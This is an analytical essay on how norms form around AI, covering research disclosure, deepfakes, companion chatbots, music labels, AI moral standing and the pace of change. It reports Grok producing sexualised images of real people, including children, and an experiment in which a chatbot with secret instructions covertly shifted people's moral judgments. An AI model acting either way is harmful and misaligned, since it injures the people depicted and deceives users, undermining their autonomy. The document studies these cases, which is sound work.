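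Disclosure of AI use has gone much less smoothly. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI, nearly always a requirement to disclose. AI-assisted writing grew as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. The study also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 disclosed AI help with writing.

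Researchers estimate how much writing is AI-assisted by tracking words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "underscore". They project how often these words would have appeared without AI and compare that with how often they do appear. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) used this method and found signs of AI in 89% of biomedical papers by December 2025. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) put the share in astronomy at 54% for 2025, and at least 36% under every set of assumptions the researchers tried. Only 0.81% of that year's astronomy papers disclosed using AI.

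These estimates depend on a guess about how people would write if language models didn't exist. Some authors may have picked up the words from their reading, while others avoid them because they have become notorious. Software that checks papers one at a time gives lower figures. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in the journal *JAMA Network Open* by March 2025, but it flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors had admitted using a model. The exact share is uncertain, but by any of these estimates most use goes unreported.

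Many scientists who don't disclose their AI use may be following an unwritten norm that differs from the journals' rule. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). Generating artificial data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, but editing a paper to make it more readable scored below 2.5. The sample was small and self-selected, but a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics had a similar result. More than 90% of them accepted AI for editing and translation under at least some conditions, as Mirończuk (2026) reports in *When disclosure rules are not enough*. If most undisclosed use is polishing, the journals' rule is stricter than the norm researchers hold.

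Researchers also have a reason not to disclose that they used a language model. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 American laypeople trusted a scientist less for delegating work to a language model than for delegating it to a PhD student. An author who discloses such use may therefore be trusted less than a colleague who did the same and said nothing.

Authors disclose AI use far more often when someone gives them a place to do it. In 2026, the computer science conference ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, and 64% of submissions included a disclosure. Some of these disclosures were a formality. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 unrelated submissions.

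Mathematicians are now debating how to disclose AI use, which in their field goes far beyond polishing text. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new preprints in two fields over five days in September 2026. About 35% reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and 56% had no statement about AI. De Bie emailed each paper's authors to ask for a statement, and several promised to add one. Springer has told De Bie's journal that statements will be compulsory by the end of the year. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for every journal and conference in the field to require detailed statements.

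Existing norms can also leave a mathematical proof without an author. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from mathematicians, restates the traditional norm that authors understand their argument and have checked it themselves. AI can now produce arguments that the person who asked for them can neither follow nor verify. The 2023 rule bars the AI system from being the author of such a proof, and the traditional norm bars the person. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) concludes that authorship "must be rethought".

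Mirończuk argues that contributors don't need to have been able to produce a result themselves, but must be able to understand, justify and defend each claim they make. This standard keeps the concept of an author intact for most AI-assisted work, but leaves open what a journal should do with a correct proof that nobody can defend.

### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. Sexual deepfakes are older than ChatGPT. In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting videos with actresses' faces on other women's bodies, and Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub banned such material within about three months. In 2019, Virginia extended its law on leaked intimate images to cover fakes.

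Legislators could again rely on the old concept of consent, but they had to stretch it. Laws on leaked images assumed that somebody had exposed the victim's own body, whereas a deepfake usually shows someone else's body or one that doesn't exist. The victim of a deepfake hasn't consented to being shown that way at all, much as Abigail Roberson had not agreed to appear in a flour advertisement.

The United States had no federal law on the subject until President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are "authentic or synthetic" (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Platforms had a year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, along with known identical copies (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission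 warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026).

The FTC, which enforces the removal duty, opened a complaints website and wrote to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It told them they appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to request removal, and that each violation could cost $53,088. These companies' whole business is making such images, but the duty the FTC enforces concerns what happens after somebody has put one online. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining to victims how to complain about platforms that missed the deadline.

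Minnesota banned "nudification" technology itself, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt in July 2026 that people who use such apps deserve to be shunned, but that the law was far too broad and probably unconstitutional. "Norms take time to form," he added, and the shunning was "still catching up to the technology".

The events that led to the lawsuit support that view. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it did so publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Musk joined in with a picture of himself in a bikini and later said that people who made illegal images would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several users, and Techdirt reports that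 xAI, which is being sued over the images, has sued a user.

In surveys, most people condemn sexual deepfakes made without consent, but a minority does not object to them. Thorn, a child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and 84% said that deepfake nudes harm the person they depict. Only 2% admitted to making one. In a survey of 1,700 people by the consultancy Crest Advisory for British police, also published in 2025, 13% saw nothing wrong with creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without the person's consent, and another 12% were neutral.

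The norm against publishing these images therefore looks close to settled, while the norms on making them privately and on selling tools for making them are less settled. A 2025 British law made it a crime to create one, whether or not the maker shares it. American federal law has no general equivalent for images of adults.

### Companion chatbots

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman in a café talking to an old friend, a chatbot that listens patiently and has supported her through the loss of a job. For a while it became forgetful and shallow, "but that has since been fixed". Klenk argues that such systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone who understands, even when they know it didn't.

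Existing concepts fit companion apps badly. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion app launched in 2017, removed the app's erotic role-play. Many users said that their partner's personality had changed overnight, and some described grief. A company may update a product, but if Replika is something like a partner, its users lost somebody. "Product", "friend", "therapist" and "diary" each describe part of the arrangement, and each implies different duties. In Hopster and Löhr's terms this is an overlap, though one could also call it a gap, since none of the four covers what a company owes to a person who loves its software.

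Regulators acted early, but mainly on behalf of children. The Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, partly because the app did nothing to check users' ages. American lawmakers acted after parents sued over their children's deaths. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The same month, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

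These rules extend familiar norms about protecting children from sexual material and harmful products. They do not settle whether having a companion is good for a child, and they contain very little about adults.

AI companions are already in common use among teenagers, though estimates depend on how surveys define that use. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It described AI companions as digital friends or characters designed for conversations that feel personal, and found that 72% had tried one, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. A few months later, the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 American teenagers what they used chatbots for, without mentioning companions. Only 16% said casual conversation and 12% emotional support or advice. Both surveys may be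 accurate, because a teenager who jokes with a cartoon character may count as a companion user in the first survey but only as having fun in the second.

Approval of AI companionship lags behind its use. Only about one in five of the parents in Pew's survey were comfortable with their child getting emotional support from a chatbot. In a 2025 report from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, 19% of nearly 3,000 American adults said they had chatted with an AI system that simulates a romantic partner. Yet when Pew asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 whether AI would make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships, 50% said worse and 5% said better.

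That question is about society in general, so it doesn't measure what people think of a neighbour who has an AI partner, or what they would expect of that neighbour. A social norm would settle questions such as whether a married person with an AI partner is cheating, and whether someone should mention having one on a first date. People don't yet agree on the answers.

### Labels on music and images

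In August 2022, an image Jason Allen made with the AI program Midjourney won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair, angering many artists. Within weeks, the picture agency Getty Images banned AI-generated images from its library, citing unresolved questions about copyright. But in October, its rival Shutterstock announced that it would sell images made with OpenAI's software. Both companies could set rules quickly because they controlled what they sold.

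Buyers are divided as well. In early 2025 more than 6,000 people signed a letter asking the auction house Christie's to cancel a sale of AI art, because developers had trained many of the programs on artists' work without permission. Christie's held the sale anyway and took in more than $700,000. People agree more widely that AI work should be recognizable. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 76% of American adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. About half had little or no confidence that they could.

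The best figures for music come from Deezer, a French streaming service that scans the tracks it receives. In November 2025, it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34% of the total (Deezer, 2025). By October 2026, the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of all new music on peak days (Deezer, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026).

AI tracks account for only 1–3% of Deezer's streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, faked to collect royalties. Real listeners may therefore give AI tracks less than 0.5% of their plays. Deezer leaves these tracks out of its recommendations, however, so the figure isn't a fair test of taste. Since June 2025 it has also labelled albums that contain them. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) adds that the company will delete AI tracks that fraudsters have used or that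 nobody has played for six months, and that it plans to let users hide AI music from searches by the end of the year.

Deezer commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries online in October 2025. Each heard three songs, two of them AI-generated, and 97% could not tell which were which. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, about 12% would have passed by guessing at random, so the AI songs seem to have misled people. 80% agreed that services should clearly label music made entirely by AI. Among streaming users, 73% wanted to know if a service was recommending such music, and 45% wanted to filter it out. Deezer gains from demand for labels because it sells its detection software to other companies, but Pew's independent finding about pictures and text is similar.

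Most people in the survey wanted AI-generated music to be labeled, but fewer than half wanted it removed. Labels also let people form preferences they couldn't form otherwise, since few listeners can object to AI-generated music when they can't hear the difference.

Other companies do less or take a different approach. In August 2025, a band that turned out to be AI-generated was appearing in Spotify users' weekly recommendations. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) noted at the time that YouTube, Meta and TikTok labelled AI content but Spotify did not. The next month, Spotify announced that it would show how a song had used AI if the artist or label chose to disclose it. The music shop Bandcamp banned music made wholly or mostly by AI in January 2026. China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video since September 2025.

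People have not agreed on how much AI use warrants a label. Deezer labels only tracks that are entirely AI-generated, so a singer who writes a song but uses AI to produce the drums gets no label there. On Spotify, the singer can choose whether to disclose it. Researchers likewise have trouble deciding whether help with grammar counts as AI use that they should disclose.

### What a gatekeeper can see

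The table applies the four dates to these questions. It treats authorship and disclosure separately, and it covers companion chatbots only for children and labels only for music.

| Question | Technical possibility | First hard case | First authoritative rule | Broad acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May an AI system be an author of a research paper? | 2022 | By January 2023 | January 2023 | 2023, among journals: no |
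| Must researchers disclose AI help with writing? | 2022 | By January 2023 | January 2023 | Not reached |
| May people publish sexual deepfakes without consent? | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 in Virginia, 2025 federally | Nearly reached: no |
| May children use companion chatbots? | 2017 | 2023 | 2023 in Italy, 2025 in California | Not reached |
| Must streaming services label AI music? | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 in China | Widely wanted, unevenly practised |

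Journals took eight weeks after ChatGPT's release to set their rules, compared with 13 years for the rules on brain death, because a few editors could make the decision using a familiar concept. The same editors issued the disclosure rule on the same day, but more than three years later authors mostly ignore it.

Rules about AI are easier to enforce when people can see a breach. An editor can remove ChatGPT's name from a paper's list of authors, but can't tell that ChatGPT rewrote the introduction. A platform can take down a deepfake that a victim reports, but it can't remove one that stays on somebody's phone. Deezer can enforce its policy on AI-generated music only because it built a detector. When nobody can see a breach, a rule works only if people want to follow it or expect others to, and those attitudes take longer to develop than a policy.

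### Could an AI system be wronged?

Something has moral standing if how people treat it matters for that thing's own sake. Most people think a dog has moral standing and a chair doesn't. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning able to feel. Google rejected the claim and fired him the next month.

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. Both states acted before any court had faced a serious claim on behalf of an AI system. The laws don't settle whether AI deserves moral consideration, because the law can deny personhood to something and still protect it, as it does with animals.

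Public opinion on whether AI is sentient is hard to measure because answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and 67% rated it above the lowest point on the scale. The same year, the Sentience Institute asked more than 1,100 American adults whether any existing robots or AIs were sentient, and about a fifth said yes. People can express slight doubt on a scale, which they can't do when they have to answer yes or no.

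*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, surveyed 838 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024 and a 30% chance that they would by 2034. The median researcher gave 1% and 25%. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems if they came to exist, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Both groups were split on whether anyone should create such systems. AI systems have become much more capable since May 2024, so these estimates may already be out of date.

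Most people recognise deepfakes as a wrong, though they disagree about how strictly to punish it. There is less agreement about whether AI systems can themselves be wronged, and there is no accepted test for this. A few companies have begun to act anyway. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have welfare that matters, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do.

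## Whether norms could form as fast as AI brings novelty

Journal editors decided within weeks that ChatGPT couldn't be an author, but nobody has settled whether an AI system can be wronged. If AI keeps raising questions like these, it will matter a lot whether people can answer them as fast as they arise.

Optimists expect that they can. Nobody seems to have published the optimistic argument in full, though various people defend parts of it. A reconstruction needs four premises:

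1. Shared concepts and preferences formed around past technologies in time to guide their use.
2. People will hand tasks to AI systems in small steps, which is called incremental delegation, and they can understand and judge each step.
3. With AI's help, people can settle each question before later steps depend on the answer.
4. Where they have not settled a question, they can put off using the technology or keep its use reversible.

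If all four premises are true, AI systems will always have some human intent to follow. Ronald Bailey's claim that disgust at a new technology usually turns into approval supports the premise about the past. A bolder argument, which skips most of the steps, is that once developers have built a superhuman AI that does what people want, people can use it to solve all their other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this view as common and argues against it.

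The premise that people can judge each step depends on what they can understand, while the other three are mostly about time.

### In time for whom?

Past norms rarely formed before the technology had affected anyone. IVF for married couples is the closest to an exception, since most Americans approved of it when only one child had been born through it. But surgeons took Bruce Tucker's heart four years before an American court accepted the loss of brain function as death. Cars killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s while cities were still arguing over who the streets were for. American clinics have frozen embryos since the early 1980s without an agreed rule on what to do with them.

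The premise that norms caught up with past technologies "in time" is more plausible if that means before the question changed. In 1980, doctors still faced the same question as in 1955 about when a patient on a ventilator was dead, so the Uniform Determination of Death Act was useful even though it came 25 years late. Famous cases probably make the record look better than it was, but late answers often helped.

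With AI, the questions may change sooner than that. In 2023 journals wrote their disclosure rules for software that could draft and polish text. By 2026 most authors were still ignoring those rules, and mathematicians had to decide what to do with correct proofs that no person could defend. If a norm takes 20 years to form, people could have stopped using the technology it covers by then.

### A century in a decade

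MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years. They estimate that this would require the world's research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or almost double every year. Human research effort grows by only about 4% a year. But they estimated in 2025 that the amount of research AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power available for running models grew 2.5-fold and models became ten times more efficient. Once AI systems match human researchers, much slower growth would be enough. Even in their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year.

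The estimate allows for discoveries becoming harder to make and for researchers duplicating each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, because the need for physical experiments also limits progress. They consider a century's worth of progress in a decade more likely than not.

To show what this might be like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts reach the Moon in 1929. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had had only 24 hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". On the same scale,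 Britain would have had 14 months after Louise Brown's birth to pass its law on embryos, instead of 12 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many institutions keep to fixed schedules, and that people wouldn't think, talk and learn ten times faster just because technology advanced ten times faster. If they did, the same history would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead compare the speedup to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

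Their example of a slow institution is the US Food and Drug Administration in 2020. It held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, perhaps partly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice. Yet regulators authorised the vaccine within a year of the virus's discovery, far faster than usual. Institutions can move quickly when the need is obvious, as Alabama's legislators did to protect IVF clinics in 2024.

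The claim that people speed up less than technology is therefore more convincing about accepting rules than about writing them. A few officials can write a rule quickly, but everyone else still has to hear about it, understand it and come to expect others to follow it.

Some institutions that track AI are already struggling to keep up. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* describes AI as advancing faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating, governing and adopting it. An international annual report on AI now has updates between editions, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by its team in Transformer. The article also warns that people soon treat startling new abilities as routine. If so, they may get used to a technology without asking how they ought to use it.

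### What has sped up so far

Mathematics has already sped up by much more than ten times. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and over 60 times the earlier average rate. The work is also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result for the preprints OpenAI released in October 2026, which covered 372 open problems and fully solved 63% of them.

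Other fields have changed less. METR's *Q* (2026), an August note on how much discovery had accelerated, reports a sharp rise in newly found software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. But in seven measures of how efficient algorithms are, including the strength of a chess engine, METR found no clear acceleration. (Its finding that mathematics had sped up only "somewhat" is already out of date.)

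The evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Both could be true if AI's help is keeping progress steady while each further gain takes more work. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between.

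Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers one reason for the unevenness. Several measures of AI ability started rising faster around 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, but there may not have been the same speed-up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Nobody can check whether a new moral rule is right the way a computer can check a proof, so AI's progress in mathematics is weak evidence that it will help people settle moral questions equally fast.

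OpenAI's mathematical problems were also ones that people had already posed. When doctors first met ventilated patients, they had trouble even stating the question.

### From a result to a moral question

A technical result raises a moral question only once it lets people do something new or shows them something new about what they already do. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas behind them.

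The release did start one moral argument. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson did not share that objection, though he thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. The dispute was about whether a company should release such work at all, and it would have been much the same with 100 results or 1,000. So discoveries in a field can come 60 times faster without moral questions multiplying at the same rate.

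Computer security has a similar gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. METR cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. That gap may narrow, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery.

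In the past, people also had time between a technical breakthrough and the first hard case, such as 11 years with the home pregnancy test and nine with IVF. With AI, the gap has ranged from a few weeks, for ChatGPT being credited as an author, to about six years, for companion chatbots. Software can reach millions of people without clinics or factories, so people may face new questions with less warning, even if there aren't many more of them.

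*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts questions, some of which would be at least as hard as those in the historical cases. These include what counts as death for a digital mind that can be copied or restored from a saved version, whether parents may use new technology to lock in their children's religious beliefs for life, and who may claim an asteroid's resources. The question about digital death resembles the one about ventilators, because signs of death that used to occur together would again occur separately. A digital mind could stop running without being lost for good.

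### Counting the open questions

Little's law, which the American researcher John Little proved in 1961, relates how fast things arrive to how many are waiting. If 30 customers an hour enter a café and each stays for half an hour, the café will have 15 customers in it on average. For moral questions, the same formula is:

open questions = arrival rate × average time to settle

The table uses invented numbers for illustration. It starts with a society that faces one new question every four years and takes 16 years to settle each. The 16-year figure is close to the shorter estimate for the home pregnancy test, but nobody has measured how often such questions arrive.

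| Scenario | New questions per year | Years to settle each | Open at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 16 | 4 |
| Ten times as many questions | 2.5 | 16 | 40 |
| Ten times as many, settled ten times as fast | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Ten times as many, but existing norms answer half of them and people settle the rest twice as fast | 1.25 | 8 | 10 |

If ten times as many questions arose, this society would have to settle each one in about 19 months to keep the number of open questions at four. No question in the historical cases reached both a rule and broad acceptance that quickly.

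The calculation assumes that questions arise and people settle them at steady average rates over a long period, and that people eventually settle every question. Americans have not settled what to do with spare embryos, for example, and a question like that stays in the count indefinitely.

It also assumes that having more open questions does not slow people down, though legislators, judges and newspapers can deal with only so much at once. If this society could settle no more than one question every four years, the backlog would grow for as long as questions arrived faster than that. On the other hand, different groups can work on different questions at the same time, so journal editors did not have to wait for music services to finish arguing about labels.

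The backlog would take a while to reach 40. If the faster arrivals lasted only ten years, as in a century compressed into a decade, and each question took exactly 16 years to settle, 26 or 27 would be open at the end, including all 25 that had arrived during the decade. People would have settled none of the questions raised by the rapid change while they were living through it, which is the opposite of what the optimistic argument needs.

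### One norm for many questions

An optimist can reply that people don't need a new norm for every new situation. The rule that an author must be accountable applied to ChatGPT in 2023 and now applies to systems that do research on their own. The idea of consent that Abigail Roberson appealed to when a flour advertisement used her picture without permission also applies to deepfakes. If people could settle nine in ten new questions with existing norms, ten times as many questions could arrive without adding to the backlog.

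This is the best reason to think norms could keep up, and it suggests focusing on broad principles before writing detailed rules. But a broad principle may resolve a question only in form, as the principle of consent does when people click a privacy banner just to make it go away.

One technology can also raise many questions. Approval of IVF for married couples, for example, did not settle what people thought of paid surrogacy or choosing a baby's sex. Counting new technologies could therefore underestimate the number of questions as easily as overestimate it.

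### AI as a mediator

People might also settle questions faster with AI's help. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the members ranked and criticised them, and the system revised the most popular one.

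Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The preference is modest, but unlike a human mediator, a program can work with thousands of groups at once.

In a larger exercise in early 2025, local officials asked residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, casting more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the ideas.

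Tools like these could help most when people already agree but don't know it, as in experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, where a simple poll led most groups to abandon a harmful norm. A system that could show a whole town or profession what its members want might help them abandon a real one.

Both exercises dealt with subjects that people already understood, such as public policy and the future of their own town, so they don't show that AI can help with a situation people have no concept for. It might help, since in a minute a language model can suggest ten ways to classify a case. C. Miller Fisher, who had no words for comatose patients in 1955, would probably have welcomed suggestions. But a good suggestion would not have persuaded families that a relative with a beating heart was dead.

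Some evidence also takes a fixed time to collect. Researchers had to wait for IVF children to grow up to find out whether they would be healthy adults. Parents now want to know what companion chatbots do to children who use them for years. Studying 20-year-olds who have had an AI friend since they were ten requires ten years of use, and more computing power can't shorten that. For questions like this, 1.6 years isn't enough, however well people deliberate.

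People may also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. Officials may likewise choose AI systems that agree with them. Other people may become so suspicious of persuasive AI that they stop listening to sound arguments.

### AI as a persuader

An AI system that helps people form a view can also change the view they form. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who was performing badly.

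Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed four other cases with a neutral chatbot that avoided the moral question. Everyone rated every case again straight afterwards, and 47 people did so once more about two weeks later.

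| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Avoided the moral question (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

These are large effects for such short conversations. On Cohen's *d*, a standard measure on which 0.8 counts as large, the shift towards strictness was about 1.6 straight afterwards and more than 2 after two weeks. The shift towards leniency was about 0.8 and then about 1. The effects lasted over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues say they also grew stronger, but the ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversations.

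Because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, some of the change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time. The comparison with the neutral chatbot doesn't rule this out, because ratings in that condition started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses did.

The effect was also narrow, since the chatbot had little lasting influence on how severely people wanted to punish the acts. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the manipulation, though the evidence is indirect.

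A much larger project suggests that the general finding about persuasion holds beyond a few dozen people in Hong Kong. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments on political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

The same ability can correct mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

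Teng's chatbot was following secret instructions, so the experiment shows what a company could do, not what ordinary chatbots do. It also used familiar kinds of wrongdoing that people presumably already had views on. A chatbot may influence people more on questions they have never considered, because they have no earlier view to weigh against what it says. Researchers could test this by asking users of different companies' chatbots the same unfamiliar question and seeing whether their answers diverge over time.

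If millions of people form their first opinion on a new question while talking to a few companies' chatbots, they may agree very quickly. AI systems would then have a clear wish to follow, but the systems or the companies behind them would have helped to create it. This is a problem for the optimistic argument, which treats human wishes as something that AI systems follow. The agreement would also be weak evidence that the norm was good, as it was after the motoring groups' campaign against jaywalkers.

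### Waiting and keeping choices reversible

If people can't settle a question in time, they may still be able to wait. An AI system can follow a wish to wait, so the argument could still hold even if norms form slowly.

Scientists have successfully paused research before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed on safety precautions that let most of the work resume, and the US government issued guidelines the next year. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the people who might have broken the pause had agreed to it.

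Waiting has worked less well when others could carry on. Private American clinics went ahead with IVF without federal money, and He Jiankui edited embryos despite widespread bans on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Companies and countries that hold back on AI may also lose ground to competitors that don't.

Some of the people building AI want a way to slow it down. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement called "Pacing the frontier", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The statement calls for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for managing the speed of AI development. Demand from so many insiders suggests that the existing tools are not good enough.

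People can delay one use of a technology without stopping all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree, at least for a time, not to send probes to settle other star systems, so that people could first work out how to govern settlement there. Countries could also agree in advance on rules for using resources in space that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Rules like these let people put off a decision without predicting when they will need to make it.

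But some opportunities disappear while people wait. Nobody knows now who will control the most powerful AI systems, so almost everyone has a reason to support limits on that control. Once the likely winners are known, they will have less reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that the last major international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. A rule adopted as a stopgap may therefore still be in force after everyone who wrote it has died.

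Keeping a choice reversible can be just as hard. Kansas City could reconsider its jaywalking ordinance much more easily than it could bring homes and shops closer together again. Replika's developer could remove a feature with a software update, but users had already become attached to their companions. If some AI systems turn out to have moral standing, a later norm could protect future systems but could not undo the harm people had already done to earlier ones.

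AI could even make some choices harder to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe treaties that automated armies would enforce indefinitely, even if every country involved regretted signing. A society that wanted to be able to change its mind would have to avoid making such commitments.

People may never make a choice, even when it stays open to them. Freezing an embryo is a very reversible decision, since a couple can still use the embryo, donate it or discard it years later. In the United States, freezing gave each couple more time to decide, but it also meant that the country never had to.

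## Whether people can form preferences about what they do not understand

Extra time helps people only if they understand what they are choosing. A couple deciding about a frozen embryo may find the choice painful, but they know what an embryo is and what would happen to it under each option. The optimistic argument depends on AI continuing to create choices like this, in steps small enough for people to understand and judge.

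### What the past cases had in common

Someone could explain each of the three historical technologies to a lay person in minutes: a ventilator keeps a body breathing after the brain has stopped, IVF fertilizes an egg in a dish, and a social network lets strangers look at a profile meant for friends. In 1978 Gallup's interviewers described IVF in a few sentences, and 87% of the adults they asked then gave an opinion.

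Such an explanation doesn't settle the moral question. Leon Kass and Robert Edwards both knew what an embryo was but disagreed about what people owed it. Many people still don't know that a brain-dead donor's heart is beating, but a doctor could tell them in one sentence, and they would then know what they were agreeing or objecting to.

There is almost no historical evidence on how people respond to something that nobody can explain to them. The closest case is online tracking. Most people can understand that a shop keeps a list of what they bought, but they find it much harder to picture what a company could infer from thousands of such records, and norms about tracking have not settled.

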